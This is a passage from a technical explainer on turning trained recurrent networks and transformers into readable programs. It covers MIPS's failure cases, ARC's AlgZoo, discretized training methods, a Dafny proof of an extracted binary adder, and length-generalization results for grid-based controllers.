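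Searching with a higher limit on formula length would be feasible. With three variables and one constant, there are about 2.6 million formulas with seven symbols and 30 million with eight. With two variables, there are about 530 million formulas with ten symbols. Adding the maximum as an operation would require even less computation, because the formula would then need only three symbols.

Offsets could still make the conversion harder. The three successful programs with a nonlinear update over integers all start at 0 and contain no offset. If the integer autoencoder had counted backwards from 99, as it did in many of the affine programs, the update would have needed a minimum and an extra constant instead of a maximum, which takes more symbols.

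### Too many labels to try

The parity of the last four bits needs 16 states, so there are 16! ways to assign labels. MIPS did solve the version with the last three bits, which has 8!. Noise is unlikely to have caused the failure, since the network's typical error is below 0.001.

Much of that search is redundant. Each assignment belongs to a set of 384 equivalent ones, which differ only in the order of the four bits and in which bits have 0 and 1 swapped. Trying one from each set would leave about 54 billion assignments. At a million per second, the search would take about 15 hours instead of eight months, though it might miss a slightly shorter version of the program.

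Other tasks fail because they have the wrong number of states. MIPS labels 2, 4, 8 or 16 clusters with bits, but binary division by 3 needs six. Long division starts with the highest bit. At each step, it doubles the remainder and adds the next bit. If the result is 3 or more, it writes a 1 and subtracts 3. Otherwise, it writes a 0. The hidden state has to hold the bit just written and the remainder, which is 0, 1 or 2. All six combinations occur. Division by 5 needs ten states, and division by 7 needs fourteen. Treating the states as integers doesn't help, because the formula for the remainder has seven symbols, which is too many.

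Detecting whether the last three bits alternate also needs six states. Detecting whether the last four alternate needs eight, the same as the parity of the last three, so MIPS should have succeeded. It may have failed because the start of the list, before any bits have arrived, needs a ninth state.

### Hidden numbers with no clear purpose

None of this explains why MIPS solved the running total modulo 3 but not modulo 4. The number of states, four, is a power of two, and there are only 24 ways to label them. The formula `(b+a)%4` is as short as the one for modulo 3. Even if 4 weren't an available constant, `ba+3>%` would compute it in six symbols.

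The difference may come from the size of the hidden state. The modulo 3 network has one hidden number, which must be a rescaled copy of the output. The modulo 4 network has two. Some combination of them gives the output, but the rest of the hidden state need not follow a simple rule. MIPS needs a short formula for every variable, so the program fails if even one variable doesn't have one.

Sorting all 62 tasks by the length of the hidden state shows a clear pattern:

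| Hidden numbers | Affine networks solved | Networks with ReLUs solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 6 | 7 of 11 |
| 2 | 7 of 7 | 4 of 14 |
| 3 or more | 9 of 10 | 0 of 14 |

Extra hidden numbers do little harm in an affine network, where every column has a linear formula. But when the network had ReLUs, MIPS never succeeded with more than two hidden numbers. Task difficulty could also explain this pattern, because harder tasks tend to need longer hidden states. However, MIPS also failed at detecting even numbers, an easy task that needs no memory and has a formula of only four symbols, `x2%D`. The network that the search found for this task has five hidden numbers and 163 ReLUs.

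For perfect squares, the search chose a network with a hidden state of 48 numbers. The search ranks a shorter hidden state ahead of a narrower layer, so it presumably failed to train networks with shorter ones. Better training could therefore help with extraction too, and the researchers list it first among future improvements.

### Two affine networks that failed

Both failures among the affine networks could come from the shortcut for finding the grid, which keeps the longest of the candidate vectors V, WV, W²V and so on.

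The task `Parity_Bits_Mod2` outputs whether the number of bits so far is odd, so the output alternates between 1 and 0 whatever the bits are. Its network needs only this update, where b is the bias:

```
new h = −h + b
```

The input has no effect, so V and all the candidates are zero. The hidden state moves only because of the bias, which the shortcut leaves out. The slower method based on greatest common divisors would have worked on the two points 0 and b.

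In the magnetic field task, the effect of a push on the velocity turns by 45 degrees at every step and grows by a factor of √2. After eight steps it has turned full circle and is 16 times as large. The oldest pushes therefore give the longest candidates. In a list of ten, the four longest would come from pushes eight and nine steps old. A grid built from these four would contain only velocities that are multiples of 16, so a velocity of 1 would have no label. If this is what happened, the fix is simple, because the effects of the two most recent pushes in each direction do span the whole grid.

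### Memory that grows with the list

A palindrome reads the same in both directions, so a program has to remember every bit so far to recognise one. If the strings 11010 and 11000 are each followed by 01011, the first becomes a palindrome and the second doesn't, so the two must lead to different states. The same argument works for any two different strings of equal length. A list of 10 bits therefore needs at least 2^5 = 32 states halfway through, and a list of 20 needs at least 2^10 = 1,024, so any finite state machine is right only up to some length.

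Nested brackets also need more states as the list grows, but not nearly as many. In a list of ten, brackets nested six or more deep can't all be closed, so seven states are enough, one for each depth from 0 to 5 and one for strings that can no longer balance. An extracted table could therefore pass every test on lists of ten and fail on lists of twenty.

Integer variables remove this limit, even for palindromes. Here x is the current bit:

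```
start:   a = 0, b = 0, p = 1
update:  next_a = a+a+x
         next_b = b+p*x
         next_p = p+p
output:  1 if a equals b, otherwise 0
```

The variable `a` is the string read as a binary number, and `b` is the same string read backwards. For the string 1, 0, 1, both are 5, and for 1, 1, 0, they are 6 and 3. This program fits the MIPS template, each of its formulas has at most six symbols, and it works for any length because Python's integers have no maximum size. But MIPS can only extract a method that the network has learned, and the palindrome network, which has 18 hidden numbers and 86 ReLUs, almost certainly learned a different one.

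### Networks that people can't explain either

Automatic extraction is hard, so it helps to compare it with how well people understand networks of this size. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of explaining neural networks, released *AlgZoo*, a test set of RNNs and transformers trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights. The largest one that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights.

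They spent the most time on RNNs that output the position of the second-largest number in a list. The hidden state starts at zero and follows a simple rule:

```
new h  = ReLU(W h + V x)
scores = U h     (after the last number)
```

The network outputs one score for each position, and its answer is the position with the highest score. The inputs are random real numbers, not integers, so the hidden states don't form a finite set and MIPS can't build a lookup table.

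ARC also has a stricter standard for explanations. A short program for finding the second-largest number is easy to write, but it doesn't explain why a particular network gets 95.3% of lists right. ARC wants an estimate of the network's accuracy derived by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples.

For the same amount of computation, the estimate should be at least as close to the network's true accuracy as one obtained by testing the network on random lists.

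The other, called surprise accounting, measures in bits how much coincidence the explanation leaves unexplained. For example, checking that a weight is positive adds one bit, because it could just as well have been negative. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization used to select it.

The smallest network has 10 weights and handles lists of two numbers. The difference between its two scores is piecewise linear, and each piece has the form p × (first number) − q × (second number). On four of the six pieces, the signs and relative sizes of p and q guarantee the right answer. On the other two, p and q have to be equal, and they are equal to within about 1 part in 2^11. That mismatch gives an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2^11, which matches the measured rate of about 1 in 13,000. The checks add up to about 40 bits of surprise. ARC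 considers this a plausible match for the amount of optimization, and so considers the network fully understood.

The analysis also led to a perfect version with simple weights:

```
W = [ −1   1 ]     V = [  1 ]     U = [  1  −1 ]
    [  1  −1 ]         [ −1 ]         [ −1   1 ]
```

For the list 5, 3, the hidden state is (5, 0), then (0, 2). The scores are −2 and 2, so the output is the second position, which is correct.

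The 32-weight network handles lists of three with 98.5% accuracy. Checking every piece separately would no longer be an adequate explanation, so the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the work. Their estimate roughly matches the result from sampling, but they are less sure that they fully understand this network.

The next one they studied closely has 432 weights and 16 hidden numbers, and handles lists of ten. Part of it is easy to read. After rescaling, two of the hidden numbers, here called p and q, approximately follow this rule:

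```
new p = ReLU(p + q)
new q = ReLU(x − p − q)
```

The sum p + q is the largest number so far (or zero if all were negative). On the inputs 3, 1, 4, the pair is (0, 3), then (3, 0), then (3, 1), so the sum is 3, then 3, then 4. This is the same running maximum that MIPS could not turn into a program.

Three more hidden numbers each compute a maximum minus the latest input. One uses the maximum of all inputs so far, and the other two each leave out one recent input. Leaving out an input lowers the maximum only if that input was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest input. The researchers used this idea to build by hand a network with 22 hidden numbers and 99% accuracy.

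They got no further with the trained network. Most of its other 11 hidden numbers have dense connections, and the small errors in the approximations add up. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as random sampling does.

Two readers took up the challenge in the comments. One found that four of the hidden numbers depend on the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that change with how long ago the largest appeared. This fitted the data very well (R² = 0.992, where 1 is perfect), but the reader hadn't worked out how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

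The other reader, Martin Keane, found that the network reaches 100% accuracy when every input except the two largest is set to zero. Removing almost any hidden number did serious damage, so there was little to discard. In Keane's account, the hidden state moves along a spiral, and its angle encodes the position. A smaller shift separates the lists where the largest number comes first from those where the second-largest does. An angle is continuous, so rounding to bits or to a grid would help little here.

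Someone replied to ask whether this could become an estimate of the accuracy, derived from the weights rather than from observed correlations. Keane then worked out which ReLUs are active at each step, which makes the rest of the calculation linear for each pair of positions. That describes the network in much more detail, but it isn't yet the estimate ARC asked for.

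## Does it work better to build discreteness into the network?

MIPS trains an ordinary network and then rounds its hidden states. The alternative is a network whose internal choices become discrete during training, which leaves little or nothing to round.

Rounding afterwards puts no limits on what the network can learn, and in principle it works on a network that somebody else has already trained. But nothing in ordinary training guarantees clusters or a grid, and MIPS failed to convert 30 of its 62 networks. Building discreteness in reduces this risk at a price. The network can express less, and it is harder to train, because gradient descent relies on small changes having small effects, while a discrete choice jumps. It is also a special-purpose network, so its program doesn't explain any network that people already use. (In practice MIPS doesn't either, since it trains a new RNN for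 each task, but at least the RNN is of a common type.)

### What rounding can throw away

The usual way to train a discrete choice is to relax it into a weighted mixture of all the options. Training adjusts the weights, and at the end only the option with the largest weight remains. But that option alone can behave differently from the mixture.

*Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) gives the example of a neuron with two input bits, A and B. The neuron has learned a weight of 0.4 for the gate that outputs A, 0.3 for the gate that outputs B, and 0.3 for OR.

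| A | B | Output of the mixture | OR | Gate with the largest weight (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mixture is closest to OR, but picking the largest weight gives A, which is wrong in the second row. MIPS avoids this mistake because it rounds values the network computes, not weights on competing options. According to *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026), the most likely gates may not form the best discrete network even when rounding doesn't hurt performance.

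Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, measured such losses in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. Their agents follow short if-else programs. To balance a pole on a moving cart, for example, this program earns the maximum score:

```
if 0.16 + 0.31*position + 2.1*velocity + 6.6*angle + 2.3*angular_velocity < 0:
    push left
else:
    push right
```

An earlier method, π-PRL, trains a mixture of programs of different depths, keeps the likeliest one and then fine-tunes its constants. DiPRL pushes the mixture towards a single program during training and skips the fine-tuning. These are the average rewards over three runs:

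| Task | π-PRL mixture | After discretization | After fine-tuning | DiPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching a key and unlocking a door | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Pushing an object | −82 | −103 | −80 | −79 |
| Running over hurdles | 250 | −849 | −444 | 724 |
| Crossing a maze | 363 | −506 | −224 | 220 |

Fine-tuning recovered the whole loss on the door and pushing tasks, but less than half of it on the other two. The runs varied a lot (the −849 has a standard deviation of 627), so the exact figures mean little. In the maze, DiPRL's final program also earned less reward than the π-PRL mixture, although it ended closer to the goal.

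DiPRL works by penalizing entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the candidate programs:

```
H = − sum of p × log(p) over all candidate programs
```

H is zero when one program has all the probability. The likeliest program always has a probability of at least e^(−H), so discretization can delete at most 1 − e^(−H) of the total. The entropies that Hu and colleagues report for the maze put this limit at about 76% for π-PRL and 4% for DiPRL. They also prove a limit on the resulting change in reward:

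```
change in reward ≤ Δ × (1 − e^(−H)) / (1 − γ)
```

Δ is the largest possible difference in value between the deleted and the kept programs, and γ sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, the division multiplies the limit by 100, so the guarantee is loose.

It also covers only the choice of program, but the conditions are soft during training too. If the two sides of an "if" differ by only 0.1, the mixture weights the branches 0.52 and 0.48, while the final program runs only one of them. In the hurdles task, the π-PRL mixture had almost no entropy left, so there was hardly anything to delete, yet its reward still collapsed. Hu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the switch to hard thresholds. DiPRL apparently also makes that switch at the end, so low entropy can't be the whole reason for its better result there.

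### How early to force a choice

Forcing the choice too soon also lowers the reward. On the door task, DiPRL earned 0.95 with a target of 10% of the maximum entropy, but only 0.61 with a target of zero, because some runs settled on a poor program before exploring better ones. But with too weak a penalty, the reward fell from 0.62 to 0.13 at discretization. DiPRL therefore adjusts the penalty's strength automatically, starting near zero.

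*Learning Compact Boolean Networks* (2026) found a similar trade-off in image classifiers made of logic gates. Fixing the gates layer by layer during training shrank the loss from rounding, and training ran 1.8 times faster once four layers were fixed. But fixing every layer did not give the best accuracy, probably because the network had too little freedom left to learn. *Mind the Gap* (2025) instead computes the outputs with discrete gates and uses the smooth mixture only to work out how to change the weights. This greatly reduces the loss from rounding, though learning may be slightly slower.

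### An ordinary RNN with a nudge

Training can also encourage hidden states to cluster while the network stays continuous. Ginn and colleagues did this to build finite-state transducers, which are finite state machines that rewrite one string as another. They trained a simple one-layer RNN to predict each piece of the output and penalized updates that magnified differences between hidden states. When differences shrink at every step, the states tend to settle around fixed points.

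After training, they clustered the hidden states and used small classifiers to split the ambiguous clusters. They discarded rare transitions as noise, then merged equivalent states.

Unlike the MIPS tasks, theirs use real words. Inflection turns "run" plus grammatical tags into "runs", pronunciation turns spelling into phonetic symbols, and normalization turns historical spellings such as "thaire" into modern ones. Averaging their published scores over languages gives:

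| Task | Languages | From the RNN | OSTIA, a classical algorithm | Other comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 22 | 76% | 16% | 90% for transducers written by people |
| Pronunciation | 15 | 33% | 6% | none |
| Normalization | 7 | 51% | 44% | 37% for leaving the word unchanged |

The inflection results are impressive, since writing one such transducer by hand took about forty hours. For Cebuano, the extracted machine is as accurate as the handwritten one, at 86.5%, but has 280 states instead of 30.

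Pronunciation went badly mainly because the RNN reads from left to right. The next letter determines whether "c" sounds as it does in "cat" or in "cent", and splitting can't separate the two hidden states until the network has read that letter. The machine could wait for the next letter before producing a sound, but the training data paired each sound with its own letter.

It is less clear how much the special training helped. Ginn and colleagues report that the penalty made extraction more robust. But two other training objectives did about as well as theirs on four datasets, although they had expected theirs to be necessary for well-separated states. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise offers both routes, for agents that see only part of their surroundings. It either applies a standard automata-learning algorithm to the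 behaviour of a trained RNN or trains an RNN with a special encoding of its hidden states.

### The Discrete Transformer

*Weights to Code* goes further and redesigns the network. Its Discrete Transformer is a restricted version of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer has no hidden state that passes from step to step. Instead, a mechanism called attention gathers information from earlier positions, and small networks then process the result at each position.

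An ordinary transformer stores information in long vectors, where many features overlap. The Discrete Transformer instead keeps a list of separate numbers at each position. Every component reads a few numbers from the list and appends its result as a new entry, so earlier results stay unchanged and separate.

Each attention head copies one number from one earlier position. It can select the position by distance or by comparing values, but it always copies the number unchanged. Small modules do all the arithmetic, each taking two numbers and producing one. The final output is a weighted sum of everything on the list.

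The network has to learn which numbers each module reads and which position each head copies from. Every option has a score, and a temperature controls how strongly the network prefers the highest. In the basic version of the rule, each option gets a share proportional to e^(score / temperature). For three options with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the shares are:

| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
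|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 33% | 30% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | practically 0% |

During training, the temperature falls from 10, where all options get similar shares, to 0.1, where one option gets nearly everything. The full rule also adds random noise to the scores and gradually switches to a function that can make shares exactly zero. The network generally learns to give the right answers slightly before its choices settle. Slow cooling especially helps large networks. In one with more parts than it needed, extending training from 25 to 50 passes through the data cut the squared error on the spring task from 0.0037 to 0.0000024.

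Extraction then handles attention heads and modules separately. For each head, it tests whether the head always copies from a fixed distance back or always copies the largest or smallest number in a recent window. The few heads that matched neither pattern did not affect the output. For each module, a symbolic regression tool called PySR evolves formulas until one fits the module's inputs and outputs. The method then works backwards from the output, dropping entries with tiny weights and replacing each remaining entry with its formula.

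For tasks that need memory, the network also sees the earlier outputs. In the spring task it normally finds this rule, where x is the input and y the output:

```
y_t = y_(t−1) − y_(t−2) + x_t
```

When the researchers hid the two latest outputs, it found another:

```
y_t = −y_(t−3) + x_t + x_(t−1)
```

Both are correct, because applying the normal rule to y_(t−1) turns one into the other. This steering is an advantage of a network with separate, labelled parts. MIPS has no comparable control over which algorithm its RNN learns.

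### Formulas that are only nearly exact

The program for the parity of the last two bits is an example of the output. Here x is the current bit, p is the previous bit, and the coefficients are the published two-decimal values. Two heads copied p, so their weights of 0.10 and 0.07 add up to 0.17.

```
m      = 3.57 × (p − 0.41) × (x − 0.41) − 0.61
output = −0.56 × m + 0.17 × x + 0.17 × p
```

Multiplying this out gives:

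```
output = 0.990x + 0.990p − 1.999xp + 0.006
```

For the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, the outputs are 0.006, 0.995, 0.995 and −0.014. Rounding the coefficients to whole numbers gives x + p − 2xp, which is exactly the parity. With all its decimals, the program has a typical error of about a millionth, but it becomes exact only after rounding. MIPS also rounds, but it rounds the hidden states before looking for formulas, so its version, `a ^ c`, is exact from the start.

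Rounding can't rescue every formula. In the program for a running total modulo 3, let s be the old total plus the current number:

```
m      = 1.25 / (s + 0.59) + 1.05 / (s − 2.53) − 1.69
output = −0.53 × m + 0.16 × (old total) + 0.15 × (current number)
```

| s | Output | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.99 or 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.99 to 2.01 | 2 |
| 3 | −0.01 or 0.00 | 0 |
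| 4 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 5 (old total 2, current number 3) | 1.32 | 2 |

If the inputs are only 0, 1 and 2, s never exceeds 4 and the program's rounded output is always right. But the program is a curve through the five points from s = 0 to s = 4, and it fails at s = 5. The MIPS program for this task, `(b+a)%3`, contains the actual rule and works for any whole numbers. Both programs score 1.00 in the comparison.

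### The comparison with MIPS

*Weights to Code* compares the two methods on 24 tasks with whole numbers and adds five with decimals. Accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct after rounding.

| Task | MIPS | Discrete Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 18 tasks, including running sums, parity and XOR | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Maximum and minimum of the last two numbers | 1.00 (see below) | 1.00 |
| Binary addition | 1.00 | 0.99 |
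| Balanced parentheses | failed | 0.98 |
| Binary division by 3 | failed | 0.67 |
| Motion in a magnetic field | failed | 0.02 |
| Five tasks with decimals | not applicable | typical errors below 0.01 |

The scores of 1.00 for MIPS on the maximum and minimum of the last two numbers are puzzling. *Weights to Code* attributes its MIPS results to the MIPS paper, *Opening the AI Black Box*, but neither task is among the 62 in that paper. The closest tasks in it are the maximum and minimum of all numbers so far, and MIPS failed both.

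That leaves 22 shared tasks. MIPS solved 19 of them, including all 18 that the Discrete Transformer solved. Even the 0.98 on parentheses is less impressive than it looks, because always answering "not balanced" would score about 0.945 on random strings of ten brackets. For division by 3, always answering 0 would score 0.60 on random ten-bit numbers. A score of 0.99 on binary addition could mean that up to 10% of ten-digit sums contain a wrong digit, whereas the MIPS adder is provably correct.

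The other 40 MIPS tasks are missing from the comparison. The stated reason is that the formula language, essentially addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, can't express rules such as the one for palindromes. This can't explain every omission, since the sum of the last three numbers, which needs only addition, is also missing. MIPS failed on 27 of the missing tasks, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether built-in discreteness would fix its failures.

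The clear gain is in the tasks with decimals, such as an exponential moving average, where each output is a weighted average of the previous output and the new input. MIPS can't handle these tasks because it needs states that it can label with bits or integers.

The two methods also fail at different stages. In all four of the Discrete Transformer's failures, the program's error is about as large as the network's training error, so the problem was in training rather than extraction. MIPS could fail only at conversion, because its benchmark contains only tasks that the RNNs had learned.

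The Discrete Transformer can see its earlier outputs, which makes some tasks much easier. In running parity, the previous output is the only memory the task needs, so the network just has to XOR it with the current input bit. An RNN has to learn to store the running parity itself. In binary addition, the carry isn't visible, so the network has to compute it from the previous position's two input bits and output. That may be why addition needed the largest network in the comparison. *Weights to Code* acknowledges that tasks which pass information along a sequence may need more layers as the sequence gets longer.

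The limit of two inputs per module can also hinder training. With two layers, the network could compute the parity of the last three bits as one XOR followed by another, but it failed to learn this, with a typical error of 0.47. Modules with three inputs solved the task almost perfectly. But more inputs also make the search for formulas harder. Going from two inputs to four made the error on the running total modulo 3 about ten times larger.

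## Can an extracted program be proved correct?

A MIPS program counts as a success if it passes every test, but it could still fail on an untested input. A proof covers those inputs too. In formal verification, a computer checks a proof that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. *Opening the AI Black Box* includes one such proof, for the binary adder.

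### The Dafny proof

The researchers used Dafny, a programming language in which the programmer writes the specification next to the code and an automated theorem prover checks that the two agree. The keyword `requires` introduces a precondition, which must hold before the program starts. The keyword `ensures` introduces a postcondition, which the program guarantees when it finishes. These are the most important ones for the adder:

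```
requires  s.Length == 10 && t.Length == 10
ensures   BitAddition(s, t) == sresult
```

Here `s` and `t` are the two bit strings and `sresult` is the program's output. `BitAddition` computes the reference answer to compare with `sresult`. It turns each string into a 10-bit number, adds the numbers with Dafny's built-in addition, and turns the result back into bits.

A theorem prover can't check each pass through a loop separately when the loop may run any number of times. The programmer therefore supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and stays true after each pass. Dafny checks both properties and can then assume the invariant is true when the loop ends.

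The adder's main invariant defines the carry in terms of the input and output bits at the previous position. There is a carry if both input bits were 1, or if exactly one was 1 and the output bit was 0. In the second case, the output bit is 0 only because a carry came in, so a carry also goes out. Another invariant uses this rule to specify every output bit written so far.

Dafny checked the proof automatically, but people had to translate the Python program into Dafny, write the specification and come up with the invariants. The 11 lines of Python became 113 lines of Dafny, many of them for converting between bit strings and numbers. The proof doesn't cover the translation. For example, the Dafny version declares the variable `a` but never uses it, and writes each output bit directly into the result. It's easy to see that this makes no difference, but Dafny didn't check it. *Opening the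 AI Black Box* says this manual work should ideally be fully automated. The researchers published no proofs for the other 31 programs.

### From ten bits to any length

The researchers also write that the proof covers any binary numbers, not just those in the test set. But the precondition requires each string to have exactly ten bits, so there are only 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible pairs. An ordinary computer can test them all within seconds. For this length, testing every pair would be as conclusive as the Dafny proof.

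The claim is nevertheless true of the algorithm, and a short induction proves it. Read the bits processed so far as numbers, with the lowest bit first. After i positions, the following equation holds:

```
output so far + 2^i × carry = (first i bits of s) + (first i bits of t)
```

Before the first pass, i is 0 and both sides are 0. Now suppose the equation holds after i positions, and let c and d be the next two bits and b the old carry. The adder's formulas guarantee this:

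```
new output bit + 2 × new carry = b + c + d
```

The new output bit has place value 2^i, and the new carry has place value 2^(i+1). So the left side of the main equation grows by 2^i × (new output bit + 2 × new carry − b), which equals 2^i × (c + d). The right side grows by the same amount, so the equation still holds after i + 1 positions.

The output at the end of the strings is therefore the correct sum, except that the program drops any final carry. Adding a zero as the highest bit of both numbers prevents this loss. To prove the general result in Dafny, one could use the main equation as a loop invariant and replace the 10-bit numbers in the specification with integers of unlimited size.

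### An unreadable program can be correct

The adder is short enough for a person to check by eye. The program that MIPS extracted for `Sum_Last5` without using the normalizers is not. It is supposed to output the sum of the last five numbers, and x is the current number:

| Variable | Starting value | New value |
|---|---|---|
| a | 198 | −b + c + 190 |
| b | −11 | b − c − d − e + x + 480 |
| c | −3 | b − e + 8 |
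| d | 483 | −b + e − x + 472 |
| e | 0 | a + b − e − 187 |

The output is 483 − d, using the new d. On the inputs 3, 1, 4, d is 480, 479 and then 475, so the outputs are 3, 4 and 8, which are correct so far.

Substituting backwards proves that it is always correct. Let x0 be the current input, x1 the one before it, and so on. Each line below replaces the remaining variables with the formulas that produced them, which goes back one more step:

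```
output = 483 − d                               (current value)
       = x0 + b − e + 11                       (values 1 step back)
       = x0 + x1 − a − c − d + 678             (2 steps back)
       = x0 + x1 + x2 + b − c + 8              (3 steps back)
       = x0 + x1 + x2 + x3 − c − d + 480       (4 steps back)
       = x0 + x1 + x2 + x3 + x4                (5 steps back)
```

In the last step, for example, c + d is (b − e + 8) + (−b + e − x4 + 472), which equals 480 − x4. All the variables and constants cancel, leaving exactly the sum of the last five inputs.

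For the first four outputs, the substitution reaches the start of the list before everything has cancelled. The leftover terms then have to be zero for the starting values:

| Output | Leftover terms | With the starting values |
|---|---|---|
| First | b − e + 11 | −11 − 0 + 11 = 0 |
| Second | −a − c − d + 678 | −198 + 3 − 483 + 678 = 0 |
| Third | b − c + 8 | −11 + 3 + 8 = 0 |
| Fourth | −c − d + 480 | 3 − 483 + 480 = 0 |

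So the program is correct for lists of any length containing any whole numbers, including negative ones. The paper's appendix prints it with different starting values for four of the variables (b = −10, c = −2, d = 482 and e = 1), which also pass all four checks. Four conditions on five variables leave one free choice, which only affects the value of 483 − d before the first input, and the program never outputs that value.

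With the normalizers, the same task gives a program that needs no proof. All five variables start at 0, and they simply hold the last five inputs:

```
next_a = x,  next_b = a,  next_c = b,  next_d = c,  next_e = d
output = a + b + c + d + e
```

Both versions are equally correct, but the untidy program stores the same information in a scrambled form. For example, 480 − c − d always equals the latest input, and b − c + 8 equals the sum of the last two inputs.

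A computer could prove programs like these correct without any algebra. Affine programs only add up inputs with fixed coefficients and constants, so two runs are enough. Running the program on twenty zeros gives the constants, and running it on a 1 followed by nineteen zeros then gives the coefficients. If both outputs are correct, so is the output for every list of twenty numbers. This works for all 19 MIPS programs of this kind (with ten-number lists where the loop has ten steps).

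### A correct program doesn't prove that the network is correct

Three claims are easy to confuse: the program meets its specification, the program and the network give the same outputs on every input, and the network meets the specification. If the specification determines every output, any two of these claims imply the third. But a proof that the program is correct establishes only the first. The Dafny proof would be the same if somebody who had never seen the network had written the adder.

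The network for `Sum_Last5` could be wrong on some lists where the extracted program is right. The network's test loss corresponds to a typical error of about 0.13, which disappears when its outputs are rounded to whole numbers. But an unusual list could push the error above 0.5, and the test batches contained only a tiny fraction of the possible lists. The rounding in MIPS can also remove the network's mistakes, which makes the program behave differently from the network.

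Running the network on every pair of ten-bit numbers could settle all three claims for ten-bit addition, and it would be quick because the network is so small. The researchers don't report doing this, and it wouldn't prove anything about longer numbers.

If the program replaces the network, only the program has to be correct, but people who keep using the network also need a proof about the network.

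### Learning from an expert's actions

Papazov and colleagues proved results for inputs of every length, but for a different kind of recurrent network, one that controls a head moving around an unlimited grid of cells. At each step, the network reads the symbol in the current cell, writes a symbol there, and either moves the head or stops. The grid holds the numbers, so the hidden state only has to track what the controller is doing. In MIPS, the hidden state is the only memory.

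The main type of controller is a differentiable finite-state transducer (DFST). For each symbol x, it has three matrices of learned weights:

```
new h = A[x] h
write = the symbol with the highest score in B[x] h
move  = the direction with the highest score in C[x] h
```

The network has no ReLUs, but it can imitate any finite state machine. If the machine has 11 states, h can have 11 numbers, with a 1 for the current state and 0 for the others. A[x] then moves the 1 to the next state.

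For each task, the researchers wrote an expert controller by hand and recorded the symbol it read, the symbol it wrote and its movement at each step, but not its internal state. The network learns from these recordings to predict the expert's next action.

They chose recordings of the expert's actions because of Gold's theorem, which rules out identifying every computable function from input-output pairs, even if the learner can choose the inputs. Roughly, the problem is that a candidate program may keep running without giving an answer, and the learner can't tell whether it ever will. A recording shows how many steps the expert took, so the learner knows when to give up on a candidate. Papazov and Flammarion had proved in earlier work that recordings are enough in principle, but also that no method can learn every expert from a reasonable (polynomial) amount of such data.

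A serious drawback of recordings, though, is that somebody must already have a working algorithm to record, so the network learns to copy an existing method instead of discovering a new one.

### From three digits to 5,000

The expert for binary addition erases the last digit of the second number and takes it along the row below to a marker under the matching digit of the first number. It adds the digit there, passes any carry to the left, moves the marker one place and fetches the next digit.

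The DFST learned this from 25 recordings of sums with at most three digits per number. It then added numbers of 5,000 digits, the longest tested, without a single wrong action. Adding two numbers that each consist of 5,000 ones takes 50,070,010 actions. The other arithmetic tasks also went well:

| Task | Recordings | Longest numbers in training | Weights | Longest numbers tested | Training set-ups that passed at this length |
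|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 891 | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 8,227 | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 5,280 | 1,000 digits | 3 of 9 |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 162,108 | 1,000 digits | 2 of 9 |

To pass, a network had to match every one of the expert's actions on ten random pairs of numbers and on all pairs in which each number repeats a single digit. All nine set-ups for binary addition passed on random 5,000-digit numbers, but four failed on repeated digits. Two more common types of recurrent network also passed at full length on both binary tasks.

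The most ambitious task was to simulate Turing machines. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape. It can compute anything an ordinary program can. The universal controller reads the rules of any such machine from the grid and carries them out, using three bookmarks that it can place and jump back to.

The network for this task has 4,335 weights. It learned from 75 recordings of five programs, with inputs of at most five symbols. It then matched the expert on ten programs with inputs of 500 symbols, the longest tested. Five of these programs were not in the training recordings, including one that reverses its input and one that copies its input. The longest run took more than 15 million actions.

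### Why long tests aren't enough

A perfect result on 5,000-digit numbers doesn't prove that 5,001-digit numbers will be added correctly. To show the risk, Papazov and colleagues built a 14-state controller that matches the expert for binary addition whenever the first number has at most three digits. If the number is longer, the controller stops at the fourth digit without finishing the sum. It still fits every possible training recording perfectly. Some of the trained networks were large enough to learn this false rule, but most of those generalized to 5,000 digits. The researchers take this as evidence that gradient descent favors rules that keep working on longer inputs, but they don't know why.

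They also prove that no algorithm can calculate a safe test length for every pair of grid controllers. For any Turing machine, one can build two controllers that simulate it for as many steps as their input has symbols. The two act identically unless the machine halts within that time, in which case their last actions differ. If an algorithm could calculate a safe test length for every such pair, testing the controllers up to that length would reveal whether the Turing machine ever halts, which no algorithm can decide in general.

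The MIPS adder doesn't have this problem, because it is a finite state machine without a grid. A computer can compare two such machines on inputs of every length by checking every pair of states that they can reach together. With four states each, there are at most 16 pairs.

### Two ways to extract a machine

For the grid controllers, the researchers needed a proof for each machine, so they first had to extract machines small enough to analyze. One procedure works on ordinary DFSTs and groups hidden states by distance, much like the older clustering methods. It runs the trained network on new inputs and links any two hidden states that are less than a distance ε apart. Each connected group becomes one state. If the same group and symbol lead to several groups, the procedure merges those groups. If a group would need two different actions for the same symbol, ε is too large, so the procedure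 halves it and starts again. Finally, it merges states that behave identically.

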